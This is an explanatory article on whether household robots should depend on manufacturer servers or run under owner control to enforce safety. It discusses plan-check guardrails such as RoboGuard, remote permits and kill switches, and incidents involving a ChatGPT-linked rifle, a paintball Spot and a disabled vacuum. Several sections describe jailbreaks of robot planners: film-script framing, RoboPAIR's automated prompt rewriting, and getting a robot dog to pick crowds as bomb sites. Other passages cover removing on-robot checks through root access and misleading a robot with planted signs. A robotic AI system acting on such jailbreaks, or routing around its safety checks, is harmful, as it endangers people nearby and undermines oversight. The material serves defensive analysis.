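# Cloud-Tethered or Local Control of Robots as a Means of Enforcing Safety

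## Where a robot's decisions are made and what its owner can switch off

A household robot that follows spoken instructions needs a lot of computing power, which can come from computers outside the robot. A robot has a *cloud tether* if it loses some or all of its functions without the manufacturer's servers. Under *local control*, everything the robot needs runs on the robot or on machines its owner controls. The choice affects price, battery life and speed. It also affects safety, because an owner can switch off or rewrite software on a machine at home but not on one in the manufacturer's data centre. A tether could therefore enforce safety rules on robots that people already own. It could also fail, leak private data or give an intruder a way in.

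The question is fairly new because robots that plan for themselves are fairly new. For decades most robots repeated a fixed program, often inside a cage, and engineers could map every path the arm might take. The Oxford researcher Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, contrasts those machines with robots that run on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Such a robot interprets an unfamiliar kitchen and plans on the spot. A cage is no use there, so much of the safeguard has to be software, which can run on the robot or in the cloud.

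### From the instruction to the motors

Suppose someone tells the robot, "Take the hot pan to the table." The microphones record the sentence, and software either converts the sound to text or feeds the audio straight into a model. A small speech recogniser can run on the robot, and larger ones can run on a computer elsewhere in the house or in a data centre.

Next a reasoning model turns the sentence into a plan. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method in which the model picks skills from a library, such as moving to a place or grabbing an object, and puts them in order. For the pan, the plan might be to go to the stove, grip the handle, lift the pan, carry it level to the table and put it down. A plan can be wrong even when the motors work well, and one error the paper mentions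 is putting a hot pan down on wood.

Planning can happen in any of the three places, though the largest models do it in data centres. Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2 (ER stands for "embodied reasoning") takes in live video, audio and text, plans the steps and leaves the movement to another model. Developers reach it through Google's programming interface (Hansen and Xu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*), so it is a *served model*, one that runs on the provider's servers and answers requests without users ever holding a copy. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, whether on the robot or on a nearby desktop computer.

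Some of the models that can now direct a robot were not built for robots. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with no task-specific training, used images to issue commands for a robot's hand. It averaged 22.48% success over 42 simulated tasks, while the best purpose-built robot model in the comparison reached 19.34%. Both rates are too low to trust either model with a dangerous task such as handling a hot pan. But GPT-6 Astra runs on remote servers, so an owner who wants the better planner has to accept a network connection.

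A *plan check* can test proposed actions against safety rules before the robot moves. Kim and colleagues call theirs a decision gate. It may use a second language model as a judge, a set of written rules, or a statistical estimate of the planner's uncertainty. When the risk is too high, the gate blocks the plan and triggers either a new plan or a question to the user. RoboGuard is a working example of a plan check. The planner can also do some of the checking itself. Hansen and Xu found that ER 2 halts a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and resumes only once the area is clear.

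A separate check of the robot's plan is worth having because people can talk a model out of its trained refusals. Barez and colleagues, using only text prompts, found that robots refused "hit that person" but complied when the request was phrased as dialogue for a film script. In one trial they got a commercial robot dog to identify crowds as the best places for an explosive device. The check needs the plan and some description of the room, and a short delay before the robot starts moving does little harm, so the check can also run on the robot, in the house or in a data centre. Most of the dispute over tethers is about this step.

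Each approved step then goes to a *vision-language-action model (VLA)*, which turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Delay from a distant server starts to matter here, because the pan is now in the air. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, presents both a large VLA and a smaller "On-Device" one that runs on the robot without a network connection. In November, Google announced a successor to the large model, which Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls its most capable VLA. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), a public summary of the smaller model's uses and limits, lists unfamiliar tasks and robots with many joints among the smaller model's weaknesses. The smaller model outputs only numbers for the robot's movements, and Google DeepMind advises builders to add a reasoning model to judge whether a task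 is safe in context, and low-level controllers for balance, force and collisions.

A computer in the same building is the middle option, and it can be the quickest. In the tests in *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026), a powerful server on the local WiFi answered up to about three times faster than the robot's own chip. The same paper cites an estimate that running the model on board can cut battery life by up to about 45%. According to *ROSA* (2026), a study of computing for robot factories, each robot still usually has its own onboard chip or dedicated graphics server. Households have less to spend than factories, and some humanoids now cost little more than $10,000. *Characterizing Vision-Language-Action Models across XPUs* (2026) found that for robots at this price, a modest processor often gives better value than a top desktop graphics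 card. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026), a survey, describes a common design that pairs a large model on a server with a compressed one on the robot for tasks that need an immediate response.

The last part is the *onboard controller*, the software on the robot that drives the motors and reacts within milliseconds. It keeps the robot upright and tightens the grip when the pan's handle slips. It belongs on the robot under every arrangement, because a slipping pan may not leave time to wait for a reply from a remote computer. According to a calculation in *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, if the motors receive 50 commands a second, a request that takes 100 milliseconds to answer spans five of them.

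Kim and colleagues place another check at this level, an action gate, which alters or blocks motor commands. In their example, a child walks into the path of a robot carrying a hot pan from the stove. A plan check with a fixed rule against hot objects near children would freeze the robot in mid-movement, still holding the pan. In their design, the plan check converts the danger into a zone around the child that the action gate can use. The zone is 1.0 metre wide, compared with 0.3 metres if the only risk were a collision. The robot slows down, goes round the child and puts the pan somewhere farther away.

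### What root access reaches

*Root access* is full administrative control of a computer. An owner with root access to a robot can disable a plan check that runs on it, because the check is just another program. The owner can stop or delete the check, empty its list of rules, replace it with a few lines of code that approve every plan, or erase the disk and install different software. Manufacturers can withhold root access by locking the robot's start-up software, but an owner who gets past the lock can still disable the check.

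Kim and colleagues insist that a guardrail be "non-bypassable", meaning that every proposal from the model must pass through it before reaching the motors. This constrains the model but doesn't stop a person who can route proposals around the guardrail. *Physical AI* warns that two programs on one computer are not independent, since a power loss or an operating system crash stops both. Similarly, a person who controls the operating system controls every program on it, including the safety software.

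A robot's owner cannot change a plan check that runs in the manufacturer's data centre, because the owner has no administrative rights on that server. But the code that sends each plan to the server and waits for approval runs on the robot, and an owner with root access can delete it. Deleting it leaves the check on the server intact, but whether the check still restrains the robot depends on what else the robot needs from the server.

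### Four kinds of tether

Manufacturers can create that need in four ways, alone or in combination.

With a *served model*, the robot's ability to understand and plan is on the server. The owner gains nothing by deleting code on the robot, because the robot has no copy of the model to run instead.

With a *remote plan check*, the planning model may be local, but the robot submits each plan to a server and waits for approval. The designer has to decide whether a robot that gets no answer refuses to act (*fail-closed*) or carries on without approval (*fail-open*).

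A *permit* is a time-limited authorisation from a server, without which the robot will not perform some or all actions. The robot needs to connect only occasionally. The closest existing mechanism is the "lease" in *Physical AI*, under which the program that executes movements accepts task commands only until a deadline on its own clock. The planning software cannot extend the deadline just by sending another command. Renewal requires a completed round of monitoring with valid evidence, and a delayed reply does not start a new lease. When the lease expires, the robot switches to a prepared fallback suited to its situation: a moving base may brake, while a gripper carrying an object may have to keep holding it. The lease guards against crashes and broken connections, whereas a permit would use the same mechanism to restrict owners. The manufacturer would decide whether to renew the permit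 and how long it lasts, such as an hour or a month.

The loosest tether is a *channel for updates and remote stops*. The robot works without it, but the manufacturer can use it to install new rules, repair flaws or halt the machine. One way to build it is a *remote-access tunnel*, a connection that the robot opens from inside and that lets someone elsewhere command it. A *backdoor* is a means of access that the manufacturer did not disclose to the owner. A remote stop is weaker than the red emergency-stop button on a factory robot because, as *Physical AI* points out, a request to cancel a task is not an emergency stop.

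| Tether | What the manufacturer can do through it | What stops working without it |
|---|---|---|
| Served model | Refuse a request, change how the model behaves, close an account, withdraw the model | Understanding and planning of new tasks; skills stored on the robot may remain |
| Remote plan check | Reject a plan, change the rules | All new plans if the robot is fail-closed; only the checking if it is fail-open |
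| Periodic permit | Decline to renew, or narrow what the permit covers | Nothing until the permit expires, then some or all actions |
| Update and stop channel | Install software, repair flaws, halt a robot | No everyday function, but the manufacturer can no longer repair or stop the robot remotely |

Any of these connections can also carry *telemetry*, the data a robot sends its manufacturer about itself and its surroundings. Any of them can also reach the whole *fleet*, all the robots connected to one manufacturer's servers, so a new rule or a mistake can take effect in every home on the same afternoon.

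### Whom the safeguard has to restrain

How much a tether achieves depends on the robot's owner. An owner who wants to use the robot to injure or spy on someone can open its case and has plenty of time to work on it. They may not even need root access, since text prompts alone overcame the safeguards on the robots in the tests Barez describes.

Other owners only want the robot to do more, such as lift something heavier than the rules allow, run a different model, or work in a cellar with no signal. These owners may mean no harm but delete the plan check with the same few commands a malicious owner would use. This can unintentionally endanger people, because the deleted check may also have kept hot pans away from children.

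An outsider who takes over a robot has probably never touched it. They may get in through a remote-access tunnel or with a stolen manufacturer password. They may also plant a sentence or image that the robot's model treats as an instruction, and Kim and colleagues count such manipulation among the threats that can get past a robot's safeguards. The owner and the manufacturer both want to keep such an intruder out. A plan check on the robot can stop an outsider who can only give instructions, but not one who has gained root access. An outsider who gets into the manufacturer's servers may be able to command the fleet.

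There are three main positions on where a robot's decisions should be made. The first is to keep the model or the plan check on the manufacturer's servers, where no owner can delete it. Advocates of the second, full local control, want everything to run on machines the owner commands, so that the robot works without the manufacturer and takes orders only from its owner. The third is to keep fast physical protection on the robot and send only some decisions, such as whether a plan has a harmful purpose, to a server.

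## The case for keeping the model or the plan check on the maker's servers

An owner with root access can delete any check on the robot, so a manufacturer that wants to keep a check in place has to put the check, or something else the robot needs, on a computer the owner can't access.

In debates about releasing AI models, the same argument is called *structured access*, which Toby Shevlane set out in *Structured Access* (2022). The developer lets people use an AI system at arm's length instead of giving out copies, to keep dangerous abilities from spreading while people can still use the safe ones. This means limiting what users can do with the system and stopping them from undoing those limits by modifying or reverse engineering it. Shevlane argued that a cloud service does both better than software on the user's own hardware. The paper is about AI systems in general, but its reasoning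 carries over easily to robots.

Mistakes are also easier to correct on a server. If the film-script trick that Barez describes gets past a check there, the manufacturer can close that loophole once, and the new rule covers every robot in the fleet from its next request. If each robot carries its own check, the manufacturer has to send out an update and hope that owners install it, and the owners who were using the loophole have the most reason not to.

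Some misuse can't be detected from any single request. Someone planning a burglary might ask a robot on Monday to note when the neighbours leave for work, on Wednesday to see which of their windows are open, and on Friday to carry a crowbar to the garden fence. A check that judges one plan at a time could pass all three, though one with a memory of earlier requests might not. A robot could keep that memory on board, but only a server could detect the same odd film-script wording in requests from 200 homes in one week.

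If all of this fails, the provider can close the account and stop answering the robot's requests, even without a better rule or a more cautious model.

### What a plan check can catch

These advantages matter little unless the check works. The best evidence that a check can work comes from *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey et al., 2025), which introduces RoboGuard, a check designed for robots whose planner is a language model.

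RoboGuard works in two stages. Before the robot starts work, its designer writes general rules, such as "do not physically harm anyone", and lists the actions the robot can perform. While running, the robot keeps a map of the regions and objects around it. A second language model, which Ravichandran and colleagues call the "root of trust", takes the rules and the map and produces specific versions of the rules for that place. In one of their examples, the map contains a person, a drill and a doorway, and the model's output is that the robot should never drive to the person, should never inspect the drill, and should leave the doorway if it goes there.

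It writes these constraints in linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing what happens over time. "Never go to the person" becomes `G(!goto(person_1))`, where `G` means "at all times" and `!` means "not". The doorway rule is `G(goto(doorway_1) -> F(!goto(doorway_1)))`, where `F` means "at some later point". That formula has no deadline, so a robot could block the door for ten minutes and still comply. RoboGuard joins all the constraints into one formula.

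The trusted model, which writes the constraints, never receives the user's request. Even if a user spends an hour getting the planner to act as if it were a character in a film, none of that conversation reaches the trusted model.

The second stage is ordinary software, with no model that can be persuaded. It converts the planner's proposal into a sequence of symbols and runs that sequence through a finite state machine built from the formula. If the sequence ends in an accepting state, the robot carries out the plan unchanged. If it doesn't, RoboGuard is supposed to repair the plan. Ravichandran and colleagues describe the result as a safe plan that stays as close as possible to what the user wanted, and a later survey, *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), credits the method with avoiding flat refusals. But the algorithm printed in the RoboGuard paper returns either the original plan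 or the safety constraints alone, never a partly edited plan.

The second stage's output will satisfy the constraints whatever plan the planner proposes. But a language model wrote the constraints, and any errors in them weaken the guarantee.

### How much it caught

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard on a navigation planner based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They gave RoboGuard three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and stay away from hazardous areas. They then tried to get the robot to carry out seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including finding the worst place to set off a bomb, blocking an emergency exit, secretly watching someone and knocking a shelf onto a bystander. They phrased each request ten ways and ran the resulting 70 prompts in three kinds of simulated surroundings built from maps of real places, for a total of 210 trials per attack.

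The unguarded planner refused nearly all the plainly worded harmful requests but did far worse against disguised ones. One disguise was a fixed template that cast the robot as the villain of a superhero film. The other was RoboPAIR, an automated attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a prompt until the robot's planner complies.

| Attack | Success without RoboGuard | Success with RoboGuard |
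|---|---|---|
| Film-villain template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prompt prepared against the unguarded planner | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, told whether RoboGuard passed each attempt | not applicable | 2.5% |
| The same, and shown the robot's map | not applicable | 2.9% |
| The same, and shown RoboGuard's constraints and reasoning | not applicable | 3.8% |
| RoboPAIR with access to all of this | not applicable | 5.2% |

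The robot completed all the harmless tasks, such as finding someone a place to sit, both with and without RoboGuard.

The lower rows of the table show how much an attacker gains from access to the check. An owner who has the check at home can read its rules and see its reasoning, while an attacker facing a server learns only whether a plan passed. Full access raises the attack's success rate from 2.5% to 5.2%, or from roughly five unsafe plans to eleven in 210 trials. Ravichandran and colleagues call this increase marginal, so it only weakly supports keeping the check out of reach. The number of attempts may matter more. The adaptive attacks used 15 model queries each, and a server could log a run of failed attempts and suspend the account partway through.

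Ravichandran and colleagues also tested RoboGuard on a real wheeled robot, a Clearpath Jackal, with 35 harmful prompts. RoboPAIR succeeded every time without RoboGuard and never with it. In one run the robot was ordered to find a person and drive into them. Its map had no person on it yet, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. When the cameras detected someone and the person was added to the map, RoboGuard produced a new constraint and blocked the collision. The result is encouraging, but the check can only account for what is on the map. Ravichandran and colleagues list this as a limitation, because a badly wrong map will lead to wrong constraints. A check in a data centre would have the same weakness, since it would rely on the map the robot sends.

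### What it cost and where it ran

Each check took one query to the trusted model and about 3,500 to 4,300 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The adaptive attacks used roughly 20,000 to 52,000 tokens. Ravichandran and colleagues conclude that RoboGuard uses few enough resources to run continuously while a robot works.

The trusted model uses some of those tokens to reason step by step before it writes a constraint. In the office-building tests, RoboPAIR succeeded 4.3% of the time against the full system and 12.8% when the researchers removed this reasoning. When they also made the model's output more random, the figure rose to 25.7%. These results give some support to a tether. If a good check depends on a model that reasons well, a data centre is a natural place for it, because it can run larger models than a robot can carry.

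The trusted model in these experiments was also GPT-4o, which runs on remote servers, so the check must have depended on a server even though the robot had a graphics card on board. Ravichandran and colleagues don't discuss this dependence or propose that a manufacturer host the check. The attackers in their tests only type prompts and never open the robot's case. The isolation that blocked those prompts would work equally well on a chip inside the robot. Moving the check to a server adds protection against an owner with root access, which the experiments did not test.

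Other researchers also recommend separating the check from the planner, but they don't say that the manufacturer should control it. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) takes a lesson from robotics, that stronger guarantees often require keeping safety separate from capability. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots on assigned missions, goes further and treats the planner as untrustworthy wherever it runs, including on the owner's machine. The planner may propose actions, but only an authenticated person can change what the robot has authority to do. For example, the robot can learn about a corridor from a notice on the wall, but the notice can't change the destination that the person signed. A separate gate then checks physical safety, because a compromised model should not interpret both the mission and the rule that limits it.

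AuthGuard-R doesn't specify who that authenticated person is. In a home, it could easily be the owner. The case for a tether also depends on the claim that someone other than the owner should have authority over some limits, such as a ban on weapons. Two companies have exercised, or reportedly exercised, that kind of authority over an armed machine.

### The rifle connected to ChatGPT

The first was OpenAI, in January 2025. An engineer who calls himself STS 3D had been posting videos of a motorised swivel chair since August 2024. By November, according to Kowatek's *Viral ChatGPT-powered sentry gun gets shut down by OpenAI*, he had used the same assembly as the base of a gun that could turn quickly to any angle and fire. His videos show only blanks and simulated lasers.

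In January he posted a video of himself commanding the gun by voice. He had connected it to OpenAI's Realtime API, which lets developers build spoken conversation into their own software and had launched the previous October (*Introducing the Realtime API*, 2024). "ChatGPT, we're under attack from the front left and front right," he said, and told it to respond. The rifle swung round and fired at the walls. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Shuts Down Developer Who Made AI-Powered Gun Turret*, the model on OpenAI's servers interpreted what he said and sent back directions, and his own machinery aimed and fired the gun.

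The model was on a server, where its user could not tamper with it, but it still did what he asked, without a disguise as elaborate as the film scripts. The video spread widely, and within days OpenAI revoked his access, as The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks developer who linked ChatGPT to weapons system* reported. OpenAI's policies forbid customers to develop or use weapons with its services, or to automate certain systems that can affect personal safety.

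It is less clear how OpenAI found out. In *OpenAI Cuts Off Engineer Who Created ChatGPT-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle*, Tangermann reports that a spokesperson told the magazine Futurism the company had "proactively identified" the violation and told the developer to stop before the magazine got in touch. That establishes only that OpenAI acted before one journalist's enquiry. Gizmodo reported that the company had viewed the video, but the statement it quotes doesn't mention a video. OpenAI had promised monitoring when it launched the service, as Semafor's *New OpenAI update brings advanced voice features to any app* noted, so its own systems may have flagged the developer. But the timing fits the viral video better, because if monitoring had caught the first test of the gun, he would probably have lost his access before he had anything to post.

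### The paintball gun on Spot

In 2021 the Brooklyn art group MSCHF mounted a paintball gun on the back of a Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. Members of the public took two-minute turns driving the robot around a gallery over the internet and shooting at the art.

Boston Dynamics didn't have to detect the plan to mount a paintball gun on Spot, because MSCHF told the company about it. In Digital Trends' *They strapped a paintball gun onto a Spot robot*, Michael Perry, a vice president at Boston Dynamics, said MSCHF had approached the company months earlier about a project, and he suggested having the robots paint pictures in a gallery. The group went quiet, then came back and revealed its plan. The company objected that it didn't want people to use Spot that way.

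Boston Dynamics tries to prevent misuse by screening buyers before a sale. It checks them against a US government list of people barred from receiving exports, and Perry said it had recently turned down a haunted house that wanted to use Spot to frighten visitors. But the company can't tell from screening what a customer will do with the robot a few months later, and by then MSCHF owned its Spot outright.

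Matt Rayfield, a programmer at MSCHF, thought Boston Dynamics could shut the robot down because the documentation seemed to imply it. He found this strange, since the group had bought the robot, not leased it. Perry said nobody at the company could switch the robot off remotely. But if Boston Dynamics learned that someone was using a robot illegally or harmfully, it would revoke the licence that let the robot connect to its server for software updates, and then "the robot won't be active anymore". Perry didn't explain how losing updates would stop a robot from walking, or how long that would take.

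He also said it was "unclear" whether the paintball project broke the terms of service, and that the company was considering its legal options. The company was already publicly condemning the project and warning of consequences for the warranty. *Spot*, a news report posted by CommunityNews, explained that a voided warranty could leave the robot without updates. Vice's *Boston Dynamics* took the company's statement to mean that it had no control over a Spot once it had sold one, and approved, arguing that manufacturers already restrict too much of what people do with their own property. By Perry's account, the company did keep some control after a sale.

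The event went ahead on 24 February 2021. What happened to the robot is disputed, or at least poorly documented. The Conversation's *Is Spot a good dog?* reports that the show ended with Spot "failing to function correctly" and gives no cause. In *Spot's Rampage*, Rayfield recalls that the robot "didn't make it very long". The gallery Perrotin, which shows MSCHF's work, states that Boston Dynamics first offered the group two free robots if it took the gun off, and later disabled the robot remotely through "an undisclosed backdoor". MSCHF covered the dead robot in as many guns as would fit and exhibited it in 2022 as a sculpture, *Spot's Revenge*.

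That is one side's account, and Boston Dynamics does not seem to have confirmed it. It is believable because Perry had described a way to do this a couple of days before the show. If the company used the licence, the gallery's word "undisclosed" is an exaggeration, since Perry had told a journalist about that method and MSCHF's own programmer had guessed at something similar from the paperwork. If Boston Dynamics got into the robot some other way, the word may be fair.

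### What the contract allows

Boston Dynamics has since made its rules on weapons plain, at least for customers who rent. Its *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2025), dated 11 December 2025, prohibits customers from using Spot to deliberately harm or intimidate any person or animal, as a weapon, or "to enable any weapon". Firing a paintball gun in an empty gallery would be hard to defend under that wording. The company can also treat a customer as in default before any violation occurs, once it has credible information that the customer intends to break an important term.

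If a customer defaults, Boston Dynamics can give ten days' written notice and then cancel the lease, demand the remaining rent and claim damages that include the value of the robot. It also reserves the right to repossess the robot "wherever found" without notice. The lease's general cap on damages doesn't apply to a customer who breaks the weapons rule.

Remote disabling does not appear in the document. The closest provision is the software licence, which Boston Dynamics grants "subject to your compliance with the Lease". A customer who mounts a gun loses the right to run the software that makes Spot walk. This gives the company legal grounds to disable the robot, and another clause preserves any other remedy the law allows. But a customer who read all five pages would learn that someone might come to collect the robot, not that the company might be able to disable it remotely.

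These are lease terms, and MSCHF was a buyer. Boston Dynamics can repossess a leased Spot because it still owns it. Against someone who has bought the robot, a licence that the company can revoke remotely may be the only quick remedy it has. Manufacturers of household robots would mostly be in that position, since their customers will often own the machines. (Spot itself is an industrial robot, and the lease forbids unstructured use in the home.)

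### How the companies found out, and what the users had left

These two episodes give almost no support to the claim that a server can spot misuse across many requests, which is an important part of the case for a tether. In the Spot case the company learned from the user, and in the rifle case the company may have learned from social media. Both users wanted an audience, so the engineer posted his rifle online, and MSCHF told the manufacturer its plan and then invited the public to join in. Someone who meant to hurt people would do neither. Boston Dynamics' current lease lets it collect data on how its robots perform and what customers do with them, but the purposes it lists are customer support and product improvement, not looking for misuse.

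Knowing early did not ensure that a company acted, either. OpenAI acted within days of the video. Boston Dynamics knew about the gun before the show and could revoke the licence, but it either let the show happen or failed to stop it in time. Perry's comments suggest that the company had not decided whether this use was bad enough to justify disabling a customer's property. A manufacturer that can disable its robots remotely has to make that decision in every case, and the decision is much harder for an art project than for a bomb.

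The cases support the argument most strongly on withdrawal of access, though they differ in how much the user lost. The engineer lost the part of his machine that understood speech, but he kept the motors, the gun and the software that aimed it. These had all worked before he added OpenAI's model, and as Gizmodo pointed out, he could have replaced that model with an open-weight one. MSCHF, if the gallery is right, was left with a robot that couldn't walk. Boston Dynamics had made the whole machine and controlled the licence for the software that moved its legs, which is much harder to replace than a chatbot.

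## The case for robots that run entirely under their owner's control

MSCHF's programmer found it strange that the seller might still be able to switch off the Spot robot MSCHF had paid for. Advocates of local control share this reaction. They think whoever buys a robot should decide what it does, and that this is safer as well as fairer.

Advocates' first reason is that the people near the robot are the ones it can hurt. Those people can also see what is happening, while a remote check has only the plan and the map that the robot sends. Suppose an old man falls beside a burning stove and his daughter tells the robot to drag him into the hall. A rule against pulling people by the arms, though sensible in almost any other situation, would block the command. She couldn't change a rule on a server in time, and perhaps couldn't change it at all. If she controlled the robot, she could have set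 it up beforehand to let her override the rule.

The second reason is security. An intruder can't command a robot through the manufacturer's servers if the robot doesn't accept commands from them. *A simple attack method provided access to thousands of DJI Romo robovacs* describes a recent case in which a man building a remote control for his own vacuum found that his login also worked on about 7,000 others in 24 countries. Boing Boing's book review *Zittrain's "The Future of the Internet"* (2008) adds that a tethered device treats its owner as an attacker. An intruder who takes over the device therefore controls a machine built to stop the owner from interfering. But local control prevents only attacks through the manufacturer's servers. A robot on the home WiFi can still have security flaws, and someone can still put a misleading sign in front of its camera. The owner also has to find and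 install fixes that the manufacturer would otherwise have sent.

Owner control also makes robots easier to inspect. Researchers who have the whole system can read every rule, swap the planner and repeat the same test as often as they need. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the provider can change it between tests or close the researchers' account.

A robot under its owner's control can still have a plan check. An owner could run something like RoboGuard on a computer in the house, and most owners would have little reason to turn it off. Local control gives up only the power to keep a check running against the owner's wishes, which advocates of the tether consider essential and advocates of local control consider dangerous.

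### Zittrain's tethered appliances

The best-known argument that remote control by vendors is dangerous predates robots that plan for themselves. In *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement*, a chapter of his book *The Future of the Internet*, Jonathan Zittrain (2008) described phones, games consoles and television recorders that vendors could change remotely but owners could hardly modify. Older appliances, such as toasters, stayed the same after they were sold. Zittrain wrote that the new ones were "contingent" and closer to rented goods than owned ones, even if the buyer had paid in full.

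Zittrain argues that a company may be forced to change its products in ways that customers dislike. In 2004 TiVo, which made digital television recorders, sued the satellite company EchoStar for infringing its patents, and a Texas jury found for TiVo. In August 2006 the court gave EchoStar thirty days to disable the recording function in all but 192,708 of the infringing boxes that customers already had, which meant disabling it in millions of boxes. Nobody sends officers from house to house to seize goods like these, but the boxes regularly contacted EchoStar for new software, so a single update could disable the recorders. The order was on hold during an appeal when Zittrain wrote, and no customer had yet lost a recorder.

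Zittrain's general argument is that a tether makes laws easier to enforce. Police and courts have limited time and depend on landlords, employers and ordinary citizens to cooperate, so they leave many small violations alone. With a tether, a government can give one order to one company instead of pursuing each owner. The company can then prevent a behaviour by design (which Zittrain calls preemption), alter particular devices after a court ruling (specific injunction), or report what people do with their devices. The owners don't have to consent to any of this, and they may never find out.

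A plan check on a manufacturer's server could serve all three purposes. For preemption, a government could require a rule against filming the police, which would apply to the manufacturer's whole fleet. For an injunction like the one against EchoStar, a court could order the manufacturer to reject every plan that uses a rival's patented way of folding shirts, and robots already folding shirts that way would stop within a day. Surveillance would need little extra work, since the robot already sends the server its plans and a description of the room. According to Zittrain, the FBI had at least once ordered a carmaker to turn on a car's built-in microphone remotely, and the public knew only because the manufacturer objected.

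The same server would enforce mistaken rules as thoroughly as good ones. Zittrain's example is a US-sponsored service that helped Iranians get around their government's internet filters but also tried to block pornography. It blocked every site with "ass" in its domain name, including usembassy.state.gov. A robot with a crude rule against restraining people might refuse to strap a baby into a high chair. With local control, the owner could fix the rule in an evening instead of waiting for the manufacturer to do it.

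Zittrain also worries that this kind of enforcement needs so few people. Police officers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials leak orders they think are wrong, but changing a server takes only a handful of willing employees. And once a company has built the means of control for a country with independent courts, a government without such courts can demand the same control.

These are good reasons to fear a broad rulebook but weaker reasons to fear a short list of rules about physical injury, as Zittrain largely concedes. Most of his examples concern copyright, defamation and censorship, where a court can often remedy the harm afterwards and where society sometimes benefits from tolerating a violation. Film studios, for example, opposed the video recorder but later made a lot of money from video rental. Few people would tolerate a murder, so he calls murder a good candidate for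 prevention by design, if that were possible. He also finds traffic-light cameras less objectionable than other surveillance because running a red light can injure someone.

Other legal scholars are friendlier to rules built into technology. Stanford CIS (2010), in a reply to Zittrain, names Neal Katyal, Elizabeth Joh and Edward Cheng as defending such rules because they discriminate less or work better. A plan check would treat a well-dressed owner like any other, even if a police officer would have let that owner off with a warning. Zittrain makes a similar point about the cameras, which cannot favour a driver for being rich or white.

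Adam Thierer, a free-market critic, argued on the blog Technology Liberation Front that tethered and open devices could exist side by side. CircleID's *Do We Need Two Internets* quotes him as seeing "no reason why we can't have the best of both worlds". For robots, this would mean that cautious buyers choose a tether and tinkerers choose local control. That answers a complaint about consumer choice, but it wouldn't stop dangerous owners, because they would buy a robot without a tether. In a later chapter, *Strategies for a Generative Future* (2008), Zittrain calls tethers "here to stay" and proposes protections such as a right for customers to take their data elsewhere.

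### The iLife A11 vacuum

EchoStar's customers kept their recorders during the appeal, but an engineer named Harishankar lost the use of a household robot, at least temporarily. His account spread widely in October 2025. He owned an iLife A11, a $300 robot vacuum, and began monitoring its network traffic out of curiosity. According to Tom's Hardware's *Manufacturer issues remote kill command to disable smart vacuum*, it was constantly sending logs and telemetry to the manufacturer. He blocked the telemetry addresses but left the update servers reachable. The vacuum kept working for a while, then one day wouldn't turn on.

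He sent the vacuum to the service centre, where it worked perfectly. After it was returned, it ran for a few days and stopped working again. This happened several times before the service centre told him the warranty had expired, so he took the vacuum apart.

He found a debugging connection that gave him root access without a password. The manufacturer's only protection was a missing file that made the connection drop soon after start-up, which he easily bypassed. He found the vacuum running Google Cartographer, a mapping program, to build a 3D map of his home. 80 Level's *Programmer Discovers His Smart Vacuum Was Spying on Him* adds that the vacuum was sending out his WiFi credentials unencrypted. It also had a remote-access program, rtty, that let the manufacturer run any command with root access.

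Then he found a command in the logs whose timestamp matched the moment the vacuum stopped working. He reversed the command and restarted the machine, and it worked.

If Harishankar's account is accurate, the logs and the repair show that a command disabled a vacuum whose hardware worked, and the tunnel shows that the manufacturer had a way to send such a command. None of this evidence shows who or what sent it, or why. Harishankar concluded that the command came from outside, but he left open whether it was "intentional punishment or automated enforcement". Tom's Hardware went further and wrote that the manufacturer "decided to just kill it" because he had blocked its data collection. 80 Level was more careful and wrote that either a person or a script could have sent the command.

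Readers raised other doubts. In a Hacker News discussion of the case, one commenter suspected that the vacuum had done something to the company's servers that set off an alarm. Another suggested that a simple rule might disable any vacuum that fails to reach the server for some number of days. Someone replying to a post by corbet on social media objected that the accusation depends on how a single log line is interpreted, and complained that the write-up read as if an AI had written it.

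An automatic rule seems the most likely explanation. The vacuum stopped working repeatedly, each time after a few days at home, which looks more like a timer than an employee disabling it out of spite. A rule also explains why the vacuum worked at the service centre, where technicians reset its software and connected it to an open network. A commenter in Garbi's *The Day My Smart Vacuum Turned Against Me*, a thread on the forum Lobsters, describes a similar case involving security cameras bought for a church and firewalled off from the internet. After about 30 days, the two that had once been online stopped working until they could connect again. The cameras came from a different manufacturer, so they prove nothing about iLife, but they make a timer more plausible.

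Neither Tom's Hardware nor 80 Level quotes a reply from iLife or from Zhiyi, which makes the vacuum, and neither company seems to have answered publicly elsewhere. A Tom's Hardware reader criticised the site for not asking, and suggested in the company's defence that a manufacturer that could be liable for injuries may not want its robots running where it can't monitor them. If that was its reason, the company should have told its customers. According to 80 Level, iLife had disclosed the mapping on its product page and blog, but had never said exactly what data it collected or that it could disable the vacuum.

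If a timer did stop the A11 vacuum, the machine had something very close to a permit, and its owner learned of it only by taking the machine apart. That supports Zittrain on an important point, because the same mechanism can enforce either a safety rule or the delivery of telemetry, and the owner can't tell which in ordinary use. It doesn't show that a disclosed permit limited to safety would be wrong.

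Harishankar ended up running the vacuum entirely offline, which was possible because nothing essential was on the server. He built a joystick from a Raspberry Pi computer to prove the hardware worked, and wrote his own scripts to drive the vacuum. His project page, *VacuumRobot*, describes a complete replacement for the manufacturer's software.

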